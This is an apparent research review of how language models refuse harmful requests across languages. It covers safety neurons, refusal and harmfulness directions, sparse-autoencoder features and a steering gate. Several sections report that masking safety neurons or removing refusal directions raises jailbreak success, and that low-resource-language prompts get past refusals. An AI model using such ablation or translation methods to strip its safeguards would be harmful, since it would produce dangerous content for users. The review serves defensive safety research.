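
$$I(N, x) = \lVert f(x) - f_{N}(x) \rVert_2.$$

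For each language, they averaged this importance over 802 harmful requests with refusals and, separately, over 1,000 ordinary tasks. They then listed the top 3% of neurons in each layer for each set. A language's safety neurons are those on the harmful-request list but not on the ordinary one. Excluding the shared neurons matters because over 90% of the neurons on the ordinary list were also on the harmful-request list.

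They did this in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. The neurons that another language shares with English make up less than 0.3% of the total. Masking all of a language's safety neurons raised average attack success on MultiJail from 20% to 52% in Qwen and from 31% to 67% in Llama. Masking the same number of random neurons raised it by less than 3 percentage points.

Masking only the shared neurons had a much smaller effect. In the languages other than English, attack success rose by 12 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these languages have no safety mechanism of their own and rely on the neurons they share with English. Their figures support only the weaker claim that the shared neurons contribute to refusal.

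They also report that less safe languages have fewer safety neurons, but their overlap figures seem to conflict with this. On average, 94.7% of the ordinary list was also on the harmful-request list in English, and 91.0% in Bengali. If the lists are equally long, as the 3% rule implies, removing the shared neurons leaves more safety neurons in Bengali than in English.

### A shared core found without using English as the reference

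In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) treated English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali alike, rather than comparing the others with English, which can't show whether English has a special role. They ranked neurons in the feed-forward parts of the layers (the MLPs), not in attention, by how much more active each was on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. They then took the top 5,000 in each language and kept those on all six lists, about 1,050 in Qwen3 8B and 1,350 in Llama 3.1 8B.

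Six random lists of this length would have almost no neurons in common. But shared topics could explain the overlap, as they could for parallel refusal directions, so masking the shared neurons (setting them to zero) is a better test. This raised average attack success on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama. Masking all 5,000 neurons in each language's list raised it only a little further, to 77% and 76%. The edited models must still have written coherent text, because gibberish wouldn't count as a successful attack.

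Xie and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusal, which was harder than disabling it, as it had been with the refusal direction. They recorded the shared neurons' average activity while the model was refusing in English and Chinese, then added four times that amount while it answered requests in other languages. Attack success fell from 20% to 12% in Qwen and from 36% to 31% in Llama.

Safety neurons also seem to matter in models that accept images. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that when the risk came mainly from the image, masking these neurons raised the average attack success rate across ten languages from 31% to 51%.

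### Training only the safety neurons

If refusal in other languages uses English safety neurons, training might make it use more of them. Zhang and colleagues translated their 802 harmful requests and refusals into the other languages and fine-tuned the models on all the versions. They allowed only the parameters of the English safety neurons to change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}).$$

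Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the training loss. The mask $M$ is 1 for parameters belonging to English safety neurons and 0 for all others, so training updates about 0.5% of the model.

The table gives average attack success on MultiJail in English and six other languages.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
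|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| Safety neurons, English examples only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Random neurons, all languages | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Safety neurons, all languages | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

The choice of neurons matters, especially in Qwen, where training random neurons achieved almost nothing. But in Gemma and Llama, training random neurons on the same examples achieved more than half of the reduction. Training the right neurons on English examples alone made Gemma less safe, so examples in other languages were still needed.

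Those examples need not include the test language. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of Llama's training data, attack success in Bengali still fell to 13% on AdvBench and 15% on MultiJail. The rates had been 66% on one test and 73% on the other, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which test. Including Bengali lowered the rates to 0.6% and 6%.

Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that neurons are shared across languages. They used a common method called LoRA to train small add-on modules that could change only the outputs of selected neurons. When these were the neurons shared by all six languages, the attack success rate was 7.5% in Qwen and 5.3% in Llama. The rates were slightly higher with an equally large set chosen from English alone (8.3% and 6.8%) and slightly lower with unrestricted LoRA (5.5% and 4.7%).

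Restricting training to the shared neurons had a clearer benefit for other abilities. On a multilingual test of school mathematics, Qwen's accuracy fell from 56% to 44% with unrestricted LoRA and to 45% when training was limited to the English neurons, but rose to 58% when it was limited to the shared ones. Training the shared neurons also preserved Llama's mathematics accuracy best of the three methods, though by a smaller margin.

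### What a pathway adds to a set of neurons

To study how safety neurons work together, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for pathways, or links between safety neurons in adjacent feed-forward layers. They kept a link if it passed either of two tests. The first required the two neurons to be active together more often than their separate rates would predict, and more so on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. In the second, they replaced the earlier neuron's activity with its average on ordinary requests, and the link passed if the later neuron changed more than it did when they altered random neurons. A pathway is shared if it appears in both English and the other language.

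Masking the neurons on a language's pathways raised attack success, but masking any sufficiently important neurons would do the same. Miao and colleagues therefore compared the pathway neurons in Qwen3 8B with a control group of safety neurons outside the pathways, matched for importance and activity. Masking the pathway neurons raised attack success by 61 points on AdvBench and 36 on MultiJail, while masking the control group raised it by 9 points on AdvBench and almost nothing on MultiJail. This is the best evidence that the links provide information that a ranking of individual neurons does not.

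All three neuron studies masked parts of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the masked models on MultiJail. The table shows the rise in attack success, in percentage points, after masking everything identified for a language and after masking only the part shared across languages.

| Study | Qwen3 8B: all / shared | Llama 3.1 8B: all / shared |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (attention) | 33 / 12 | 36 / 6 |
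| Xie and colleagues (feed-forward) | 60 / 53 | 50 / 45 |
| Miao and colleagues (feed-forward pathways) | 33 / 35 | 17 / 10 |

The shared part accounts for more than half of the effect in both feed-forward studies, but for between a sixth and just over a third in the attention study. The components that languages share for refusal may therefore be mainly in the feed-forward layers, although the studies also differ in their languages and neuron-masking methods.

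Miao and colleagues trained only the English pathways, again using examples in several languages. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama. In their comparison, the shared-neuron method reached 3.3% and 5.3%, at most one percentage point higher. Ordinary LoRA matched the pathway method in Gemma and was within a point of it in Llama.

The pathway method had a large advantage only in Qwen, where attack success was 8.3% with the pathway method and 24.9% with LoRA. But Qwen's attack success before training is 15.2% in one of the paper's tables and 28.1% in another. The second table covers two more languages, which can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

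English-only training also gave contradictory results in Gemma. Miao and colleagues found that it cut attack success on MultiJail to 3.9%, while Zhang and colleagues found that it more than doubled the rate. The two teams updated different parts of the layers, so English examples may transfer better through feed-forward neurons than through attention, but nobody has tested this directly.

Training on pathways had mixed effects on over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. On ordinary multilingual knowledge questions, every model refused less than 0.6% of the time. XSTest was originally in English, and the results aren't broken down by language, so they don't rule out more over-refusal in a language such as Swahili.

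The attack success rates are also less certain in such languages. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a second automatic judge agreed with it on 97% of English replies but only 65% of Swahili ones. When agreement is that low, differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### Features that predict a harmful answer

A neuron can take part in many unrelated computations. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to be easier to interpret. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) uses them to study every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi.

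They labelled each example by the model's response, not by the prompt. A "harm feature" is one whose activity on the prompt predicts a harmful answer from the model, so it may have more to do with complying than with recognising danger. A "harmless feature" predicts any other reply. The judges counted both refusals and incoherent text as harmless, so a harmless feature isn't necessarily a refusal feature.

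In every layer and language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected the five features most informative about each outcome, and the five most informative about which language the prompt was in. They compared two such lists, $A$ and $B$, in two ways. The Jaccard overlap counts identical features:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The decoder cosine similarity compares the directions $w_i$ that the features write to. For each feature in $A$ it finds the closest feature in $B$, and then it averages the results:

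$$C(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \cos(w_i, w_j).$$

Suppose the English list contains features 1 and 2, and the Hindi list contains features 2 and 3. One of the three distinct features is on both lists, so $J = 1/3$. Feature 2 has a cosine of 1 with itself, and if feature 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its closest match, $C = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$. If the Hindi list contained features 3 and 4 instead, $J$ would be 0, but $C$ could still be high if those features pointed in similar directions to features 1 and 2.

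For two lists of five random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, $C$ would average about 0.02. The English and Hindi harm features at layer 25 of Llama score 0.021, so they are about as similar as random directions.

English had the least in common with other languages in all three models, which is surprising because English refusal directions work so well in other languages. The autoencoders may be partly responsible. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent other languages weakly. Training on mostly English text could make the other languages look more alike than they are, as with the grammar features that Brinkmann and colleagues studied.

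### When changing safety changes the language

In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, harm features point in directions similar to those of language features, with average $C$ values of 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In Gemma, the values are only 0.08 to 0.13, so safety and language are largely separate.

This difference affects what happens when researchers edit the features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the five main harm features while each model was answering in Hindi:

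| Model | Similarity of harm and language features | Harmful answers, before and after | Fully fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27% → 8% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 51% → 20% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 11% → 8% | 95% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma kept replying in Hindi. However, Gemma's harmful answers barely decreased, so its edit may have had few side effects because it had little effect overall. Incoherent replies count as harmless, so they could account for all of Llama's apparent improvement, but not all of Qwen's. Qwen's harmful answers fell by 31 points, and only 21% of its replies were less than fully fluent.

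In a second, better-controlled experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated the swap with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, it fell by only about 1 point, so the entanglement between safety and language features was causing most of the language shift. However, the second swap reduced harmful answers less, from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with 15.6% after the first.

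### Is refusal decided after the languages separate?

The features that best predict harmful answers peak in late layers, between layers 19 and 31 of Llama's 32, 21 and 26 of Qwen's 28, and 28 and 40 of Gemma's 42. In Llama and Gemma, languages share the most safety features in the middle layers, as they do with other concepts, but in Qwen this sharing also peaks late.

Refusal may be determined in layers where a model's representations of different languages have begun to separate again. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found language-specific features mostly in middle to late layers, which is consistent with this idea. If this inference is right, a model could represent a harmful request the same way in English and Bengali and still refuse only the English one.

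A late peak is weak evidence of a late decision, though, because a decision made in the middle layers can become easier to detect in later ones. Late layers may also affect how a refusal is worded. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B changed some replies from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

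The closest existing test suggests that the decision happens earlier. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts model for English and major Indian languages. A classifier identified the language from the activations with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. At layer 11, where the language was hardest to identify, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of five Indian languages.

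Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 8 while the model answered harmful requests in the Indian languages turned 93% of the harmful answers into refusals. The rate fell to 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The edit therefore lost most of its effect before the languages had fully separated again.

Producing the refusal, however, seems to depend on later and more language-specific parts of the model. The experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap also peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply near the output. A shared decision could therefore fail to produce a refusal in some languages. But the overlap is only a correlation. Sarvam-30B also writes out its reasoning largely in English before it replies, so models that answer directly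 may work differently.

Activation patching could test the inference more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) used it to separate content from language in translation. The study took the activation at the last token of a prompt that a model translated well and copied it into the model's run on a prompt with the same content that it translated badly. As a control, it copied activations from unrelated sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, content began to transfer at layer 17, but a particular non-English output language was fixed only around layer 24.

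They also found a group of sparse features in the late layers that clearly distinguished related output languages, but changing these features at the last token did not change the output language. A late feature that predicts refusal might likewise have no effect on it, so the test should copy whole activations.

To test where refusal is determined, researchers could take requests that a model refuses in English but answers in Bengali, and copy the English activations into the Bengali run one layer at a time. As a control, they could copy activations from harmless English requests to see whether copying alone disrupts the reply. If refusal is determined in the middle layers, which the languages share, copying activations from those layers should produce refusals in Bengali. If it is determined later, refusals should appear only when the copied activations also switch the reply to English.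 In Sarvam-30B, the effect of a single edit faded within about two layers, so researchers might have to repeat the edit as the model generates its reply.

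## When refusal fails in a low-resource language, does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

In open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, many failures seem to happen because the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it. In most low-resource languages tested, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones on an internal measure of harmfulness, but often not high enough to trigger a refusal. This can't explain every failure, because small models often don't understand the request, and a study of four African languages found almost none of the signal that accompanies harmful requests in English.

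### Judging harm is separate from refusing

A model can fail to act on harm only if it represents harm separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that chat models do. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, looking in particular at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

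At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the models answered lay close to other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the models would answer, and the same requests lay close to harmless ones that the models also answered. The tokens in between seem to matter for refusal, because the models refused far fewer harmful requests without them.

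The difference in means at each position gives a separate direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, they followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

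The result for the refusal direction is weak evidence. That direction promotes refusal words, including "No", so the answer would have stayed the same whether or not the model's judgement had changed. A reader raised a related objection under the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that the direction may elicit refusal words without any deeper decision to decline. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, since promoting refusal words wouldn't produce "Certainly".

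Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They studied persuasion, adversarial strings and prompt templates, but not translation. If translation has the same effect, the harmfulness signal should stay high in languages where refusal fails.

### Did the model understand the request?

A model can't judge whether a request is harmful if it doesn't understand the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarise harmful requests in one English sentence and say whether they were harmful, without answering them. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, identified the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English, but only 48.4% in Haitian Creole, 27.1% in Lao and 10.0% in Igbo. Of the requests they understood,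 they labelled only about 58% to 72% as harmful.

Four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did much better. They identified the goal of 73.5% of the Igbo requests and more than 90% of those in Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and they labelled 76% to 84% of requests in these languages as harmful. But when Nawal and colleagues gave the same models a tool for fetching web pages, the models used it for 70.9% of harmful requests in these four languages, compared with 39.1% in English. They used it for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so they weren't simply more likely to fetch pages whenever a request was in Igbo.

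This is good behavioural evidence that larger models can recognise harm and still fail to act on it. But asking a model whether a request is harmful may prompt a judgement that it wouldn't otherwise make.

The same fall in refusals can reflect mostly poor comprehension in one model and a serious safety failure in another. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in seven African languages and counted "deflections", replies that neither refuse nor help, usually because the model misunderstood the prompt. GPT-3.5 refused 56% of harmful prompts in English and 18% in the African languages. Its deflections rose from 4% to 44%, while its harmful answers barely changed, from 40% to 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate also fell by 38 points, from 81% to 43%, but about half of that drop became harmful answers, which rose from 14% to 33%.

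### Harmful prompts still score higher

To find out whether models register harm when they don't refuse, Aziz and colleagues used machine translation to extend the PolyRefuse dataset to 23 languages. They tested three models on the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the models refused.

| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
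|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o mini judged the replies. In a check of 600 replies in the low-resource languages, its labels matched human labels 92.5% of the time. Most of its errors were replies it wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be slightly lower than measured.

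Aziz and colleagues then computed a single difference-in-means direction from all ten high-resource languages together. They chose the layer where removing this direction reduced refusal most (layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma). Removing it at that layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

They used the AUC to measure how well the harmfulness scores along this direction ranked prompts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, even where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

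This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation that the failures come only from poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The languages differed in the level of the scores, with harmful prompts scoring lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Qwen also needed a larger push along the direction in low-resource languages before its refusal rate peaked.

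The whole activations for harmful and harmless prompts do separate less clearly in these languages. In Qwen2.5 14B, Ivanova measured this separation with silhouette scores and found 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. The model refused least in the languages with the lowest scores. But the silhouette score depends on distances across thousands of dimensions, so it can be low even when harmful prompts mostly rank above harmless ones along a single direction.

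A high AUC doesn't prove that the model recognises harm, though, because PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and style. A model might detect from a few familiar words that a Khmer prompt concerns weapons without identifying what the person wants.

The direction may also capture more than harm. Aziz and colleagues measured it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will refuse. In high-resource languages the models refuse most harmful prompts, so the direction probably mixes harmfulness with refusal. In a language where refusal fails, a low score could mean weaker recognition of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both.

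### How a good ranking can produce few refusals

A simple example shows how a model can rank prompts almost perfectly and still rarely refuse. Suppose that in English harmful prompts have an average score of 10 and harmless ones an average of 0, and that the model refuses when the score passes 5. In another language, the averages are 4 and 1, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8. The AUC is then

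$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4 - 1}{0.8\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.996,$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

But the average harmful prompt scores 1 point (1.25 standard deviations) below the threshold, so the model refuses only about 11% of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would make it refuse about 97% of them and only 3% of harmless ones. The model can therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in this language, but its refusal threshold is too high.

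Real models don't apply such a clean threshold. Kompella and Mahajan compared cases that Sarvam-30B refused with those it answered, and found that the two groups' average scores on the harmfulness direction differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUC would be about 0.75, so the harmfulness score explains only part of why the model refuses.

They also found that the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, much as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. Even so, adding the harmfulness direction in their main test turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size, and made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

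### A gate with an adjustable threshold

If the threshold is the problem, a few examples in the target language should correct it. Aziz and colleagues built a "latent gate" to do this without changing the model's weights.

The gate first classifies each prompt. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and found ten perpendicular axes that span them all. If $B$ is the matrix of these axes, a prompt's activation $h$ has ten coordinates, $z = B^\top h$, and a logistic classifier turns them into a single score,

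$$g(z) = w^\top z + c.$$

They trained the classifier mainly on high-resource languages and used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to calibrate it and its threshold $\tau$. The gate then edits the activation along the pooled direction $\hat v$:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \lambda \hat v & \text{if } g(z) > \tau, \\ h - \hat v \hat v^\top h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

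The gate pushes prompts classified as harmful towards refusal and removes any component along the refusal direction from the rest. The size of the push, $\lambda$, is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages. Unlike a fixed vector added to every prompt, the gate can widen the gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

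The comparison included two earlier methods. CAST also adds a direction only when a prompt meets a condition, and AdaSteer adjusts how much it adds for each prompt. Aziz and colleagues adapted both to use the same examples as the gate. The table shows selectivity (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless prompts), averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
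|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Adapted AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Adapted CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Gate, 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, the gate raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and of harmless ones only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Adapted CAST did no better than the unmodified models. The figure for AdaSteer is probably too low, because its average selectivity was about 29 with its own released data, but that is still below the unmodified models.

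Without target-language examples, the gate reduced Llama's refusal of harmful prompts from 39% to 29% in Swahili and from 45% to 25% in Khmer. This can happen because the gate removes the direction when the classifier wrongly labels a harmful prompt as harmless, which prevents some refusals that the model would have produced without the gate. With 32 examples per class, the gated Llama was more selective than the unmodified model in all six languages.

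Those examples can sometimes come from a language other than the one where the gate will operate. In Gemma, classifiers calibrated on one low-resource language worked about equally well on the others. Qwen's classifiers lost some accuracy when applied to other languages, and Llama's lost much more. A developer might therefore need examples in only a few languages for Gemma, but would probably need them in each language for Llama.

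Aziz and colleagues conclude that the gate preserves the models' general abilities, because scores on a multilingual version of MMLU hardly changed. The test covered only four of the six languages, and the models scored between 23% and 35% before the edit. Guessing on a test with four options gives 25%, so in most of these cases the models had little ability for the gate to damage. The low scores also give reason to doubt how well the models understood the harmful prompts.

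### Requests that the models still don't refuse

The last two columns divide each model's remaining failures by cause. In some cases, the classifier didn't label a harmful prompt as harmful, so the gate didn't add the direction. In others, the classifier labelled the prompt as harmful and the gate added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse.

| Model | Harmful prompts still not refused | Classifier missed the harm | No refusal despite the added direction |
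|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier could fix most of Gemma's few remaining failures, but not most of Qwen's. The most extreme case is Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts as harmful but the model refused only 32.2%.

This looks like a failure to act on the harm, but the classifier was trained separately on labelled examples, so it may use information in the activations that the model never uses. The judge also counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, and Qwen's Amharic is poor enough that many of its non-refusals may have been nonsense rather than help.

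Aziz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested the gate on prompts about locally sensitive matters in Indonesia, such as religion and regional separatism, in Indonesian and three regional languages. The classifier missed only 2% to 3% of these prompts in each model. But even when the gate added the direction, Qwen failed to refuse 39% of them and Llama 50%, compared with 8% for Gemma. The cultural content didn't stop the classifier from flagging these prompts, although a classifier that labels too much as harmful would also miss few of them.

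### Little of the English signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a chatbot should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce literal versions, then rewrote the questions as people in their communities would naturally ask them.

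The retained component is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction, relative to the gap in English. At layer 16, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, with both literal and localised prompts. It was negative in half of the combinations, so the harmful prompts scored lower on average than the harmless ones.

Localising the prompts instead of translating them literally made little difference. The values changed by at most about 3 percentage points, and by less than half a point for Swahili in Llama, the only combination above 10%. Within each language, the difference vectors for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to nearly 1. These similarities are high partly because Oppong and colleagues subtracted the same average for harmless prompts from both.

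Their measure of behaviour supports the same conclusion. The models gave a list of standard refusal phrases an average probability of about 1% with either kind of prompt. But this measure probably misses many refusals, because a refusal can begin with words that aren't on the list. For Swahili, the probability averaged 0.2% across models, while Aziz and colleagues, using different prompts, found that Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen 23%.

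Oppong and colleagues think the models often understand a request but don't connect it to refusal. In their main example, Mistral 7B agrees in Swahili to a harmful request. They call the reply coherent and say the model clearly understood, but the note beside the example says it failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the localised one. The example therefore doesn't rule out that the model misunderstood the request.

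### What a small or negative gap means

A retained component below 10% doesn't mean that harm is undetectable. Take two difference vectors, one for English and one for another language:

$$r^{en} = (10,\ 0), \qquad r^{\ell} = (1,\ 9.95).$$

Both vectors have a length of about 10, but they are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. The retained component is $10/100$, or 10%. Harmful prompts in the other language average only 1 point higher than harmless ones along the English direction, which is the first coordinate. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC is still about 0.99. If the standard deviation is 3, the AUC falls to about 0.59. The retained component is 10% in both cases because it depends only on the averages.

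Most of the harm-related difference in this example lies along the second coordinate, which an English direction ignores, so a classifier that used both coordinates could separate the prompts far better. In Mistral, a classifier trained on English gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, although the Swahili difference vector pointed slightly away from the English one. Some of the signal may therefore lie outside the English direction, but the result would be the same if the classifier labeled most Swahili text unsafe.

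Negative values need another explanation. If harmful prompts have a lower average than harmless ones and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC is below 0.5 however small that spread is. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because harmful prompts tend to rank below harmless ones.

The choice of harmless prompts could produce this reversal. Oppong and colleagues took them from a prompt-safety dataset in English, general instruction datasets in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, and a corpus of parallel text in Twi. Suppose harmful Amharic prompts would average 3 points more than harmless prompts on matching topics, but the study's harmless prompts average 4 points more than those matched prompts because they differ in style or length. The measured gap would then be −1, even though the model detects the harm.

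### Swahili and Amharic in the same models

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili and Amharic, so their findings can be compared directly. The first column of figures comes from Oppong and colleagues, and the others from Aziz and colleagues.

| Model and language | Retained component, literal / localised | Refusal of harmful / harmless prompts | The same with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
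| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 53.7% / 1.4% |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 32.3% / 8.4% |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1% / −2.3% | 22.9% / 9.0% | 56.6% / 10.4% |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2% / 0.5% | 4.4% / 5.4% | 32.2% / 10.4% |

The studies agree on the best case, Swahili in Llama, which retained the most English signal and had the highest refusal rate. They disagree about the other three cases. There, Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts ranked above harmless ones more than half the time, but the retained component was negative or close to zero.

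Differences in method could account for this:

| Choice | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen | 16 in both |
| Direction | Pooled from ten languages | English only |
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations of commands and questions | Corrected translations and localised versions of Do-Not-Answer |
| Harmless prompts | The same instructions in every language | Different datasets for different languages |
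| Measure | Ranking of individual prompts | Gap between averages |

The choice of layer may help explain the disagreement in Llama. Ivanova's results for Bashkir show that a direction can be almost perpendicular to the English one at one layer and closer to it at another. But layer choice is unlikely to explain the disagreement in Qwen, because the two studies used neighbouring layers.

The pooled direction is also unlikely to explain a change of sign. Refusal directions from high-resource languages are nearly parallel, so the pooled direction should be close to the English one. Localisation isn't the cause either, since the literal prompts gave almost the same values.

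Some of the harmful prompts may be milder than others. Some Do-Not-Answer questions ask for a prescription or legal advice, which should produce a weaker signal than a request to plan a crime. But the English direction came from harmful and harmless English prompts too, so mild prompts alone wouldn't explain why the gap nearly vanishes or reverses in other languages.

The harmless prompts are the most likely cause. Only Aziz and colleagues used the same harmless prompts in every language, so their result is better evidence about whether the signal remains after translation. But their harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, which could partly explain the ranking.

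Kompella and Mahajan avoided much of this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a matching harmless one and translating both. In Sarvam-30B, the difference vectors for five Indian languages were 22 to 25 long, compared with 37.4 for English. They point in nearly the same direction as the English vector, so they retain roughly 53% to 60% of the English component, far more than Oppong and colleagues found. However, Sarvam-30B was built for these languages, so it may represent them much better than Llama represents Amharic.

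### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could combine these methods in a single experiment on Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers would translate each harmful request and a similarly worded harmless request on the same topic. The models would summarise every request in English, so that the researchers could separately analyse the requests the models understood. The researchers would then compute the AUC and the retained component for the English and pooled directions at every layer, both at the last token of the request and at the end of the prompt.

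If the models miss the harm, the AUC should stay near 0.5 at every layer and both positions, even for requests they understand. Using a direction learned from the target language itself should not raise it. If the models detect the harm but fail to act on it, the AUC should be high at the end of the request, and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt should be weak.

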